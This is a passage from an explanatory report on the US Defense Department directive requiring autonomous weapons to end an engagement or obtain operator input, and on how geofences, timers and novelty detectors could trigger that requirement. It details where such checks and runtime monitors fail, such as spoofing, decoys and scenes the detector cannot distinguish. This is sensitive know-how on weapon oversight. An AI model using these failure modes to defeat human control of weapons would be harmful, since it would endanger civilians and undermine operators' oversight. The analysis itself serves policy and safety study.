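# The requirement that autonomous weapons terminate an engagement or seek operator input

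## What the directive requires and which weapons it covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version that took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive applies to the armed services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department, and it covers the design, testing, purchase and wartime use of these weapons. Because it is internal policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it without going to Congress.

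The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete each engagement (an attack on a target) within a time, an area and other conditions that match what the commander and the operator intend. The operator is the person who operates the weapon or the platform that carries it. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Suppose a commander sends an armed drone against vehicles in one valley for the next forty minutes, and the drone reaches the far ridge without finding any. Under this terminate-or-seek-input requirement, the drone must break off or get an operator's permission before continuing into the next valley.

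A weapon can use a clock and a satellite-navigation receiver to detect that it has exceeded its time limit or left its permitted area. Detecting that the scene in front of its camera no longer resembles its training data is much harder. A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, is software designed to detect this. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises a flag when the score passes a set threshold. The directive does not mention such software or prescribe any other method for a weapon to detect that it has left its limits.

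### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radar emitters, arguably fits the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A newer example is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for something to strike) that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous.

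An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also select and engage targets by itself, but it is designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives the Navy's Aegis combat system as an example in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a line-by-line commentary on the revised text.

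A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still automatically find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide itself to the selected target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but a person largely piloted them until the final dive.

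Because that definition includes the word "intended", the same aircraft with the same software can meet it or not, depending on how a military chooses to use the aircraft. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and could carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision to engage.

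The phrase "specific target group", which the department first defined in 2023, also leaves the line unclear. The definition covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Scharre regards this as the most significant clarification in the new text because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The definition leaves open whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. If the commander meant the formation as it stood, the drones can no longer complete the engagement as intended, and the terminate-or-seek-input requirement ought to apply, but the directive offers no test for determining what the commander meant.

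The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets up a procedure for approving weapons that need no operator after activation. The text therefore does not support the claim of a Defense Department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

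### Failure and unintended engagement

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition covered only force that caused damage, but the 2023 definition also covers force that causes none, such as a missile that narrowly misses an ambulance.

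"Failure" is broader, meaning an actual or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. The listed causes include human error, bad code, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The last is about as close as the directive comes to the idea of novelty. A recognition model can run exactly as built and still fail in this sense if the enemy uses a kind of camouflage that was missing from the training data.

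Neither term exactly matches the intended limits. A drone that destroys an intended target, such as a tank, ten minutes after the attack should have ended has broken the time limit. If a drone strikes a school bus within the intended area and time, the engagement is unintended, but the drone's clock and map would not reveal the error.

In 2023 the Department of Defense added a caveat that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not reaching "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Scharre takes this to mean that the department does not expect zero failures. A weapon so quick to stop that it hardly ever fired would therefore not be what the department is asking for, however safe it was. Designers of an automatic trigger have to weigh stopping too rarely against stopping too often, and the directive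 gives no acceptable rate for either. It leaves the "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions to be set through work that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees.

### The 2012 and 2023 wordings

The requirement itself goes back to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), but in a narrower form.

| Element | 2012 text | 2023 text |
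|---|---|---|
| Intended limits | "a timeframe" | "a timeframe and geographic area", plus other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| Alternative to terminating | "seek additional human operator input" | "obtain additional operator input" |
| What testing, training and doctrine must do | "ensure" that weapons behave this way | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| What senior reviewers must do | "ensure" that the design provides for it | "verify" that the design provides for it |

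Under the old wording, a weapon with a two-hour limit and no boundary on where it flew would have satisfied this rule. Scharre concludes from the new wording that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The "other" constraints are open-ended and could include weather, terrain or the absence of civilians, if those were part of the commander's intent. This makes the rule more protective but also much harder to check, because someone has to translate that intent into limits a machine can test.

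Scharre does not comment on the change from "seek" to "obtain", but it may be the more important one for a weapon out of radio contact. Read literally, the 2012 text would have let such a weapon continue an engagement once it had requested operator input, even if it received no reply. Under the 2023 text, it must receive the input before continuing, and must terminate the engagement if none comes. It is uncertain whether the drafters intended this difference, though the plain meaning of the words favours this reading.

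The 2023 text sets stricter requirements for the weapon but loosens the standard of evidence by replacing "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls "a softer requirement". The new wording is arguably also more realistic, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle. But the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient.

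The department also dropped a 2012 design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Under that rule, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon must not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive instead covers this case through how it classifies weapons. If a drone's makers intend it to choose new targets when its link drops, it has an autonomous mode, so the design is no longer ruled out but generally needs approval from senior officials.

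Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, agreed that the new version does not radically change the old one. That seems fair for the document as a whole, but it understates the changes to the terminate-or-seek-input requirement, where the limits, the action and the standard of proof are all different.

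### Where senior officials check the requirement

The requirement appears twice in the directive. Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b), in the general policy, applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Paragraph 4.1.c.(2) is part of the senior review, the approval that certain autonomous weapons need from top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first stage, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design will complete engagements within the intended limits and will otherwise terminate them or obtain operator input. Under a separate item added in 2023, they must also verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

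This check comes before formal development, which begins at the acquisition point called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for the rest. At that stage the officials have a design and a set of test plans. They can confirm that the design provides for ending an engagement and seeking operator input, but they can hardly confirm that the finished weapon will do either at the right moment.

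The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering among the approving officials. Under the list at 4.1.d, the officials verify that operators have shown they can exercise appropriate judgment with the weapon, that tests assess reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. The list does not require them to confirm that the weapon, now built and tested, terminates an engagement or seeks operator input when it should, and neither did the list in the 2012 directive. The general policy still applies at this point, though, and a careful reviewer could treat the matter as part of reliability.

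Since 2023, the pre-fielding list has included a "monitoring regime" meant to detect and address changes in the weapon's surroundings, the data it receives and the way people use it that might lead to failures. This seems to describe a duty of the organisation more than a function of the weapon, although it resembles novelty detection. Elsewhere the directive links this kind of monitoring to decisions about when a fielded weapon needs more testing, which are made over weeks or months, whereas the terminate-or-seek-input requirement has to work in the middle of an attack. A novelty detector could serve both purposes by sending live flags to the weapon and accumulated logs to the programme office. However, a programme could run a thorough monitoring regime for a weapon that had no ability to stop itself.

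A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. For machine-learning systems, it is hard to judge whether a change is substantial. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that militaries have good reason to retrain models on fresh data from the theatre of war, and that small changes to a dataset can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A seemingly minor update could therefore change which scenes the model handles well.

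### Weapons that skip senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that target materiel in defence of deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
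- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

All four remain under the general policy, so they must still meet the terminate-or-seek-input requirement. The directive's testing rules also apply to them, whatever route they take through the acquisition system. But they are exempt from the check at 4.1.c.(2). Once the programme has documented that an exemption applies, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition procedures, and those three senior officials do not have to review how it ends an engagement.

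The department widened the exemptions in 2023. As Scharre explains, the old directive required a supervised defensive weapon to be located with the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text allows networked defence from a distance and lets the military put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The operator may then be reachable only by a data link, so obtaining operator input depends on that link working under attack.

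The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any one of the officials involved; the 2012 text named them jointly. The waiver applies to the review procedure and not the general policy, so on paper a weapon that the military rushes into service under a waiver must still terminate the engagement or obtain operator input.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion has become more important as militaries use AI to draw up target lists. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. As written, the directive does not require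 a planning tool that proposes a bad target to stop or seek operator input, even if the missile later fired at that target must do so.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on AI in national security. Section 3(a) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and called for annual reviews after that. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

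No replacement for the 2023 directive had been made public by early December 2026. On 23 September, nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the directive and its two-stage review as the rules in force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is going ahead with a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotic weapons. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the headquarters is to begin operating by October 2027.

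The memorandum does not mention the terminate-or-seek-input requirement, and its language could support either keeping or weakening it in a new version of the directive. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for AI to be controllable, and its definition of controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action, would fit the requirement well. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot stay within its intended limits to stop or seek operator input, but a revision based on the memorandum's definition of robustness might favour weapons that keep operating. The White House also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new guidance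 may never become public.

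## Turning a commander's intentions into limits a machine can test

The requirement to terminate or seek operator input applies when a weapon is "unable" to complete an engagement within the commander's intended limits. The commander may keep those limits in mind or write them in an order, but the weapon can respond only to what its sensors and software detect. If they don't detect that the weapon has broken a limit, the attack continues. Someone therefore has to turn each intention into a check that the weapon can run in flight.

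In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering munition to attack air-defence vehicles inside a 10-by-10-kilometre box within 30 minutes of launch. The munition carries a camera, a recognition model (software trained to identify vehicles in images), a clock, a satellite-navigation receiver and a radio link to an operator. The commander also has intentions that the order may not state, such as sparing civilians and any vehicle evacuating the wounded.

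Even the 30-minute limit needs interpreting, because the directive's glossary does not define "engagement". The Department of Defense writes of weapons that "select and engage targets", which suggests that an engagement begins only after selection. On that reading, a munition still searching at minute 31 has not exceeded the limit, because its engagement has not begun. It has exceeded the limit if the engagement begins at launch. A cautious designer would apply the limit to the search as well.

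The word "unable" also covers a strike that cannot be completed before the time limit, even if the limit has not yet passed. At 100 kilometres an hour, the munition needs about 8.5 minutes to cross the box from corner to corner. If it finds a vehicle in the opposite corner at minute 23, it cannot strike in time. A simple timer would let it begin the run and then abort about 2.5 kilometres short of the target. A better check would add the predicted flight time to the elapsed time and rule out the run at once.

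The glossary does not define "operator input" either. It could mean one press of a "continue" button, a new time limit, or a decision by someone who has just looked at the camera image. The directive does not specify which message allows the attack to resume, so the programmers must choose.

### Specifying operating conditions

Makers of self-driving cars have spent years on a related problem. They call the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate safely its operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) separates this from the wider operational domain, which includes all the terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic that the vehicle might meet. Engineers describe the design domain with statements about measurable attributes, because ordinary language is ambiguous and a computer must be able to read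 the description. For the munition, a limit such as "visibility of at least two kilometres" might therefore be usable where "good visibility" is not.

In aviation, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe such a domain by listing parameters and their permitted ranges. They sort the parameters into three groups:

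- environmental parameters, such as wind, dust, and the brightness and blur of a camera image;
- operational parameters, such as altitude and speed;
- system health parameters, which state whether the system must still work after a sensor or another part has failed.

The learned model inside an aircraft can have a narrower domain than the equipment around it. In one example from Kaakai and colleagues, a component used at takeoff has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level up to 15,000 feet. The engineers have too little training data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The munition could have the same mismatch if its airframe flies well in snow but its recognition model has never trained on snowy scenes.

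The definition can also include performance. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines the domain as a set of pairs (u, c), where u is the system's performance and c is the context. A pair belongs to the set if it satisfies the requirements, constraints and context the designers specified. Under this definition, the munition could leave its domain even if the weather stayed the same, for instance if its label for one vehicle kept switching between "launcher" and "lorry".

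Developers set the design domain for every mission, while a commander's intentions set the limits for a particular one. The munition can be within its design domain but in the wrong valley, or a commander can order it into a snowstorm that its developers never planned for. It has to stay within both sets of limits. Just Security treats command decisions, in which commanders set mission parameters and operational constraints, as a stage of human control separate from the operator's decisions in the field.

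Some military writers put the most emphasis on decisions made before an attack. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon without overseeing each attack. In Wood's account, commanders can do this by setting the time, place and targeting parameters beforehand, provided they know the weapon's weaknesses. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that people draw up "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous system, to keep moral and legal responsibility with them. For AI agents that help run military operations, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers may first have to specify a bounded "mission and behavioral envelope" tied to a particular role, such as planning.

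Software already does part of this translation. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I*, Anduril's Lattice software breaks an operator's high-level intent into separate tasks for a team of uncrewed aircraft, although it only proposes actions and does not authorize lethal force. But a task such as "Search the north-east quarter for launchers" specifies where the munition should go without specifying what should make it turn back.

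Deciding how many limits to list takes judgment. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* uses the example of an autonomous shuttle, for which analysts must consider how changes during operation, such as the onset of heavy rain, may affect safety. The paper calls for a specification that is "neither too sparse nor too full". It points out that with too little detail, nobody can be confident in what the specification is meant to support. Too much detail would cause a different problem for the munition, because every added condition is one more thing to sense, test and possibly get wrong.

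Some intentions cannot be translated into limits a machine can test. When the tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives, Just Security notes, confining the drones to the original search area would not settle whether they may hunt the tanks individually. A machine could test a rule such as "at least six tanks within 500 metres of one another", but the rule only approximates what the commander meant, and it would exclude a formation that spread out to 600 metres on the march.

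### Measured limits and perceived limits

A weapon can test some limits, such as those on elapsed time, position, fuel and link status, from instrument readings without interpreting a scene. Other limits, such as those on the type of target or the presence of civilians, depend on the weapon's perception. Jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals) defeat different checks.

| Limit | Kind | Sensor or check | How the check fails |
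|---|---|---|---|
| Strike within 30 minutes | Measured | Clock, plus predicted flight time | Coding error, wrong start time, unexpected headwind |
| Stay inside the box | Measured | Satellite navigation and motion sensors, compared with a stored boundary | Jamming, spoofing, mistyped coordinates |
| Keep enough fuel to reach the target | Measured | Fuel gauge or battery monitor | Faulty gauge, cold battery |
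| Keep a working link to the operator | Measured | Test messages at fixed intervals | Link carries test messages but is too slow for images |
| Attack only air-defence vehicles | Perceived | Recognition model | Decoys, camouflage, similar civilian vehicles |
| Do not attack near civilians | Perceived | Model that detects people | People under roofs or inside vehicles |
| Attack only in adequate visibility | Perceived | Estimate of contrast and blur in the image | Thin haze that hides people but not vehicles |
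| Spare vehicles evacuating wounded | Perceived | Model that looks for medical markings or stretchers | No markings, wounded out of sight |

The time and area checks are inequalities. Let T be the minutes since launch, F the predicted minutes to impact, and x and y the munition's distances in kilometres east and north of the box's south-west corner. The munition may continue only if T + F ≤ 30, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 10. The target's position must pass the same area test. Engineers call the stored boundary a geofence.

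The timer and the geofence do not need a novelty detector because the software did not learn these rules from examples, so there is no training data for an input to differ from. The timer works the same way over snow as over desert, and engineers can test the code just inside and just outside each time or area limit.

These checks fail in ways that designers can plan for. If jamming removes the satellite signal, motion sensors can keep estimating position, but the error grows. Once the error could reach 500 metres, a cautious design would shrink the box by that much on every side, to 9 by 9 kilometres. Spoofing is harder to handle because the receiver reports a false position without warning. Comparing that position with the motion sensors' estimate can expose a sudden jump but may miss a slow drift.

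Human error can also give a working check the wrong numbers. If someone mistypes the coordinates of the box, for example, the geofence will keep the munition in the wrong area. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling mistake that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, which looks normal during takeoff. They suggest cross-checking the value against an independent source of a different kind.

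Perceived limits have a deeper weakness because the check relies on the same sort of model whose errors it is supposed to contain. If the model misses the people standing beside a launcher, the munition detects no civilians and the limit appears to hold. Weather limits are partly measured and partly perceived. A thermometer measures air temperature directly, but the munition has to infer from its images whether it can see well enough to identify people on the ground.

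Commanders can sometimes replace a limit that depends on recognizing objects with one based on place or time. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration and can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks still are. The weapon then needs only a map and a clock to check these limits. This works only as long as the commander's forecast of where and when farmers will be working is right, because the weapon cannot tell that a farmer is harvesting late.

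The United States describes the same approach in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper it submitted to international talks on autonomous weapons. The paper compares using a weapon geofenced to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, to firing artillery at that area. But the munition's box covers 100 square kilometres and could easily contain villages and roads, so its geofence cannot replace target recognition. The paper also mentions sensors that detect signals civilian objects generally do not emit, such as those of enemy radar. These sensors would help against air-defence vehicles until their crews switched the radar off.

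### Novel inputs and forbidden targets

An input outside the intended limits is not necessarily unfamiliar to the system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate the two problems for software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One type of monitor checks whether the system is within its specified operating conditions, and another checks whether an input departs from the training data. In theory, they note, an input can be familiar but outside the conditions, or novel but inside them. The munition therefore has four possible cases, since an input can be familiar or novel and can fall inside or outside the limits.

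| Input | Intended limits | Instance | Perfect novelty detector | What the commander wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Inside | A known type of launcher in its usual paint, in the box at minute 12 | No flag | Attack |
| Familiar | Outside | The same type of launcher, now carrying wounded | No flag | Stop or ask |
| Novel | Inside | The same type of launcher in unfamiliar paint | Flag | Attack |
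| Novel | Outside | A civilian drilling truck, missing from the training data, with a mast like a launcher | Flag | Stop or ask |

Even a novelty detector that flags every novel input and no familiar ones matches the commander's wishes in only two of the four cases.

The launcher with wounded aboard is the most serious mismatch. If the wounded are inside, where the camera cannot see them, the image is the same as it would be if the vehicle were carrying only its crew. A novelty score depends only on the input, so it is the same for both vehicles, and any threshold flags both or neither. A better detector would not help, because the data do not show that wounded people are aboard. If soldiers were loading stretchers in plain view, the scene might look unusual enough to be flagged, but that would be luck, because a detector that measures unfamiliarity would not flag the scene if its training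 images happened to include stretchers.

Kaakai and colleagues identify a similar gap in aviation, which they call "novelty", using the word in a different sense. They mean data that fall within the stated operating conditions but would have fallen outside if the designers had listed one more parameter. In their example, the designers specify altitude and airspeed but leave out air temperature, and in warmer air the model gives a response suited to other conditions. They argue that monitoring during operation may be unable to detect such cases, since designers who could detect the missing feature would have listed it. Their main remedy is to look harder for missing parameters during design. That can solve the problem for an aircraft, which can measure air temperature, but the munition's designers could add "not carrying wounded" to the list and still have no sensor for it.

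Unfamiliar paint produces the opposite mismatch. The detector correctly flags the input as novel, but the commander would still want the attack to proceed. Stopping is defensible, since nobody on the scene has confirmed what the vehicle is, but the mission loses a valid target. An enemy who learned of this behaviour could also protect vehicles by repainting them.

For simplicity, Dario and colleagues draw their diagram with all the familiar data inside the operating conditions, because developers normally collect training data to represent those conditions. That is reasonable for a landing system whose conditions stay fixed, but not for a commander's limits, which change with every mission. Almost all the munition's training images show vehicles outside today's box and half hour, yet they all count as familiar data.

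A recognition model can also be wrong in any of the four cases. It may correctly identify the repainted launcher and misidentify an ordinary one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards the model's incorrect predictions, not by how well it spots unfamiliar data. In their experiments, the monitor that was best at spotting unfamiliar data was not reliably the best at catching errors.

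Some researchers look inside the model for signs of such errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and yield a confident answer even though the model has not detected the features it normally relies on. The paper proposes discarding predictions made without those features. Such a monitor might flag a launcher that the model has identified for the wrong reasons, but it would still accept the launcher with wounded aboard, because the model has identified that one correctly.

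### Two readings of "unable to do so"

The directive's phrase "unable to do so" could mean that the system must stop or ask only when it detects that it is unable, or whenever it is in fact unable, even if nothing on board detects this. Under both readings, a munition must stop or ask once its time limit has expired. Only the second reading imposes that duty in the case of the launcher with wounded aboard, where every check passes but the commander did not intend the attack.

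Engineering practice supports the recognition reading. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution* describes how developers of self-driving vehicles use the operational design domain to detect when the permitted conditions no longer hold and bring the vehicle to a safe state. A machine cannot respond to a condition it does not detect, so a rule that required it to do so would be a poor guide to design.

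But the directive does not say "if the system detects that it is unable". If the rule applied only when a weapon recognized a problem, a weapon with fewer sensors would trigger it less often, and a munition that cannot detect people could never break it by attacking near civilians. The directive's AI principles partly close this loophole by calling for AI capabilities with "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", which implies that a designer cannot satisfy the policy by leaving detection out. The principles do not specify how good the detection must be.

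The 2018 paper lends some support to the factual reading. In it, the United States said that even an attack on an authorized target could be "unintended" if the facts changed significantly after authorization, and gave a newly negotiated cease-fire as an example. It then cited the terminate-or-seek-input requirement, in its 2012 wording, as the rule relevant to such changes. A munition's sensors cannot detect a cease-fire, so news of one can reach it only over the radio link. If no message arrives, the time limit is the main protection, because it caps how old the commander's information can be when the munition strikes.

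For a designer, the recognition reading leads to a fairly contained job. The designer lists the conditions that the munition monitors, and testers trigger each one and confirm that the munition stops or waits for the operator. The factual reading adds the question of how often the munition notices that it is outside its limits in the first place. If the munition stops only after a flag, then:

P(stops, given outside limits) = P(flag, given outside limits) × P(stops, given a flag)

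Suppose that the munition stops after 99.9% of flags but flags only 90% of the situations in which it is outside its limits. The designer can report a success rate of 99.9% on the recognition reading, but the rate is 89.9% on the factual reading because about one in ten forbidden attacks goes ahead. The 90% is also much harder to establish than the 99.9%, because it depends on which situations the munition will meet in war and how often.

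The factual reading also changes the default. A munition that has lost its satellite signal may be unable to determine whether it is inside the box. It could continue under the recognition reading, because it has not detected that it is outside. The factual reading would require the designer to treat "unknown" much like "outside", so the munition would need positive evidence that each limit holds before it attacks. Where no sensor can adequately test a limit, such as the one on wounded passengers, the designer would need to refer the decision to an operator with better information, or the commander would need to choose a time and place where such cases are rare.

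The factual reading fits the rule's text and purpose better, since the harm to an unintended target is the same whether or not the weapon registered the problem. This reading does not have to demand perfection, because the directive asks for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, and a designer can meet that standard with a low enough rate of missed cases. Perception is the harder part, because the designer has to know when the recognition model's answers have stopped being reliable, which cannot be checked with a clock or a map.

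## How a novelty detector could supply the trigger

A novelty detector indirectly estimates whether the recognition model's answers are reliable. Neural networks tend to make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, so measuring how much an input differs from that data can warn of errors. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a detector for simulated self-driving cars. They wanted a car to be able to switch to a different controller or to human supervision when its camera images stopped resembling the training images. Directive 3000.09 has a similar requirement for weapons, but with terminating the engagement in place of switching to a different controller.

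### From camera frame to flag

Suppose the loitering munition's camera records 30 frames a second. Its software could process each frame in five steps:

1. The recognition model finds a vehicle, draws a box around it and converts the pixels inside into features, a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers describing things like shape and texture.
2. From the features, the model computes one number for each class it was built to recognize, such as "launcher", "tank" or "lorry". These numbers are called logits, and a higher logit means stronger evidence for the class.
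3. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.
4. The novelty detector computes a novelty score from the image, the features, the logits or the probabilities.
5. The detector flags the frame if the score passes the threshold, and a further rule combines the results from many frames into one decision about the engagement.

Researchers have proposed many scores for the fourth step, most of which belong to a few families. In the table, x is the image, z is its list of features, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the logits. A higher score always means a less familiar input, although several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

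| Family | Novelty score | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − the largest class probability | The trained model only |
| Energy | −log(exp f₁ + exp f₂ + …) | The trained model only |
| Mahalanobis distance | (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ), for the class with the smallest value | The average features μ of each class and a shared covariance matrix C |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from z to the k-th closest training example | The features of every training example |
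| Ensemble disagreement | Entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions | Several separately trained networks |
| Reconstruction | Difference between x and a rebuilt copy of x | A network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images |
| Density | −log p(x) | A model of how probable each image is among familiar ones |

### Scores from the model's own answers

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the largest softmax probability. An image that fits no class well should split the probability among several. They warned against reading this probability as real confidence, because a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But unfamiliar inputs still tended to get lower probabilities than correctly classified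 ones, so the score was useful for ranking inputs.

This score misses a novel object that strongly resembles one known class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained only to separate trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. A civilian drilling truck with a mast could pass as a launcher in the same way. The score can also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues found that familiar photographs containing several kinds of object produced unusually uncertain predictions, so a launcher parked beside a lorry might be flagged as novel.

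*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposes an energy score that recovers information softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 4, −4 and −5, although the evidence for the top class is much weaker in the second case. The energy scores are about −10 and −4, and the higher score marks the second input as less familiar. In one of the paper's real examples, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of −11.19 and −7.11. The method needs no retraining, so it is easy to add to an existing weapon. It still relies on the logits, though, so it would not flag a drilling truck that produces a high "launcher" logit.

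### Distances between features

Other detectors use the model's features before they are reduced to logits. The method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) treats each class as a cloud of training examples and measures how far a new input is from the centre of the nearest cloud. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the cloud's shape. For example, if launchers have a standard deviation of 10 on one feature and 1 on another, and the features are uncorrelated, being 5 away from the centre adds only 0.25 to the squared distance on the first feature but 25 on the second.

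The method assumes that the clouds have the elliptical shape of a normal distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues tested this statistically in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) and found that the features of each class were not normally distributed. Their alternative, which makes no assumption about shape, scales every feature vector to the same length and measures the distance from a new input to the k-th closest training example, with k = 50 for a training set of 50,000 images.

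Memory seems a serious obstacle only for training sets much larger than 50,000 examples, although Cai and Koutsoukos argued that real vehicles cannot store a training set for novelty detection. Sun and colleagues store only the features of each example, a list of 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, 50,000 of these lists take up about 100 megabytes.

Both distances fail if the model has not learned the features that distinguish the novel object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score did barely better than chance because the training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. A model trained to separate launchers from tanks may similarly have no feature for the medical markings on an ambulance, in which case no distance between features can reveal them.

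Even if the right feature exists, hundreds of irrelevant ones can obscure it. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score considerably by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed examples of the novel images to find those combinations, and the best choice for one kind of novelty did worse on others.

### Disagreement, reconstruction and density

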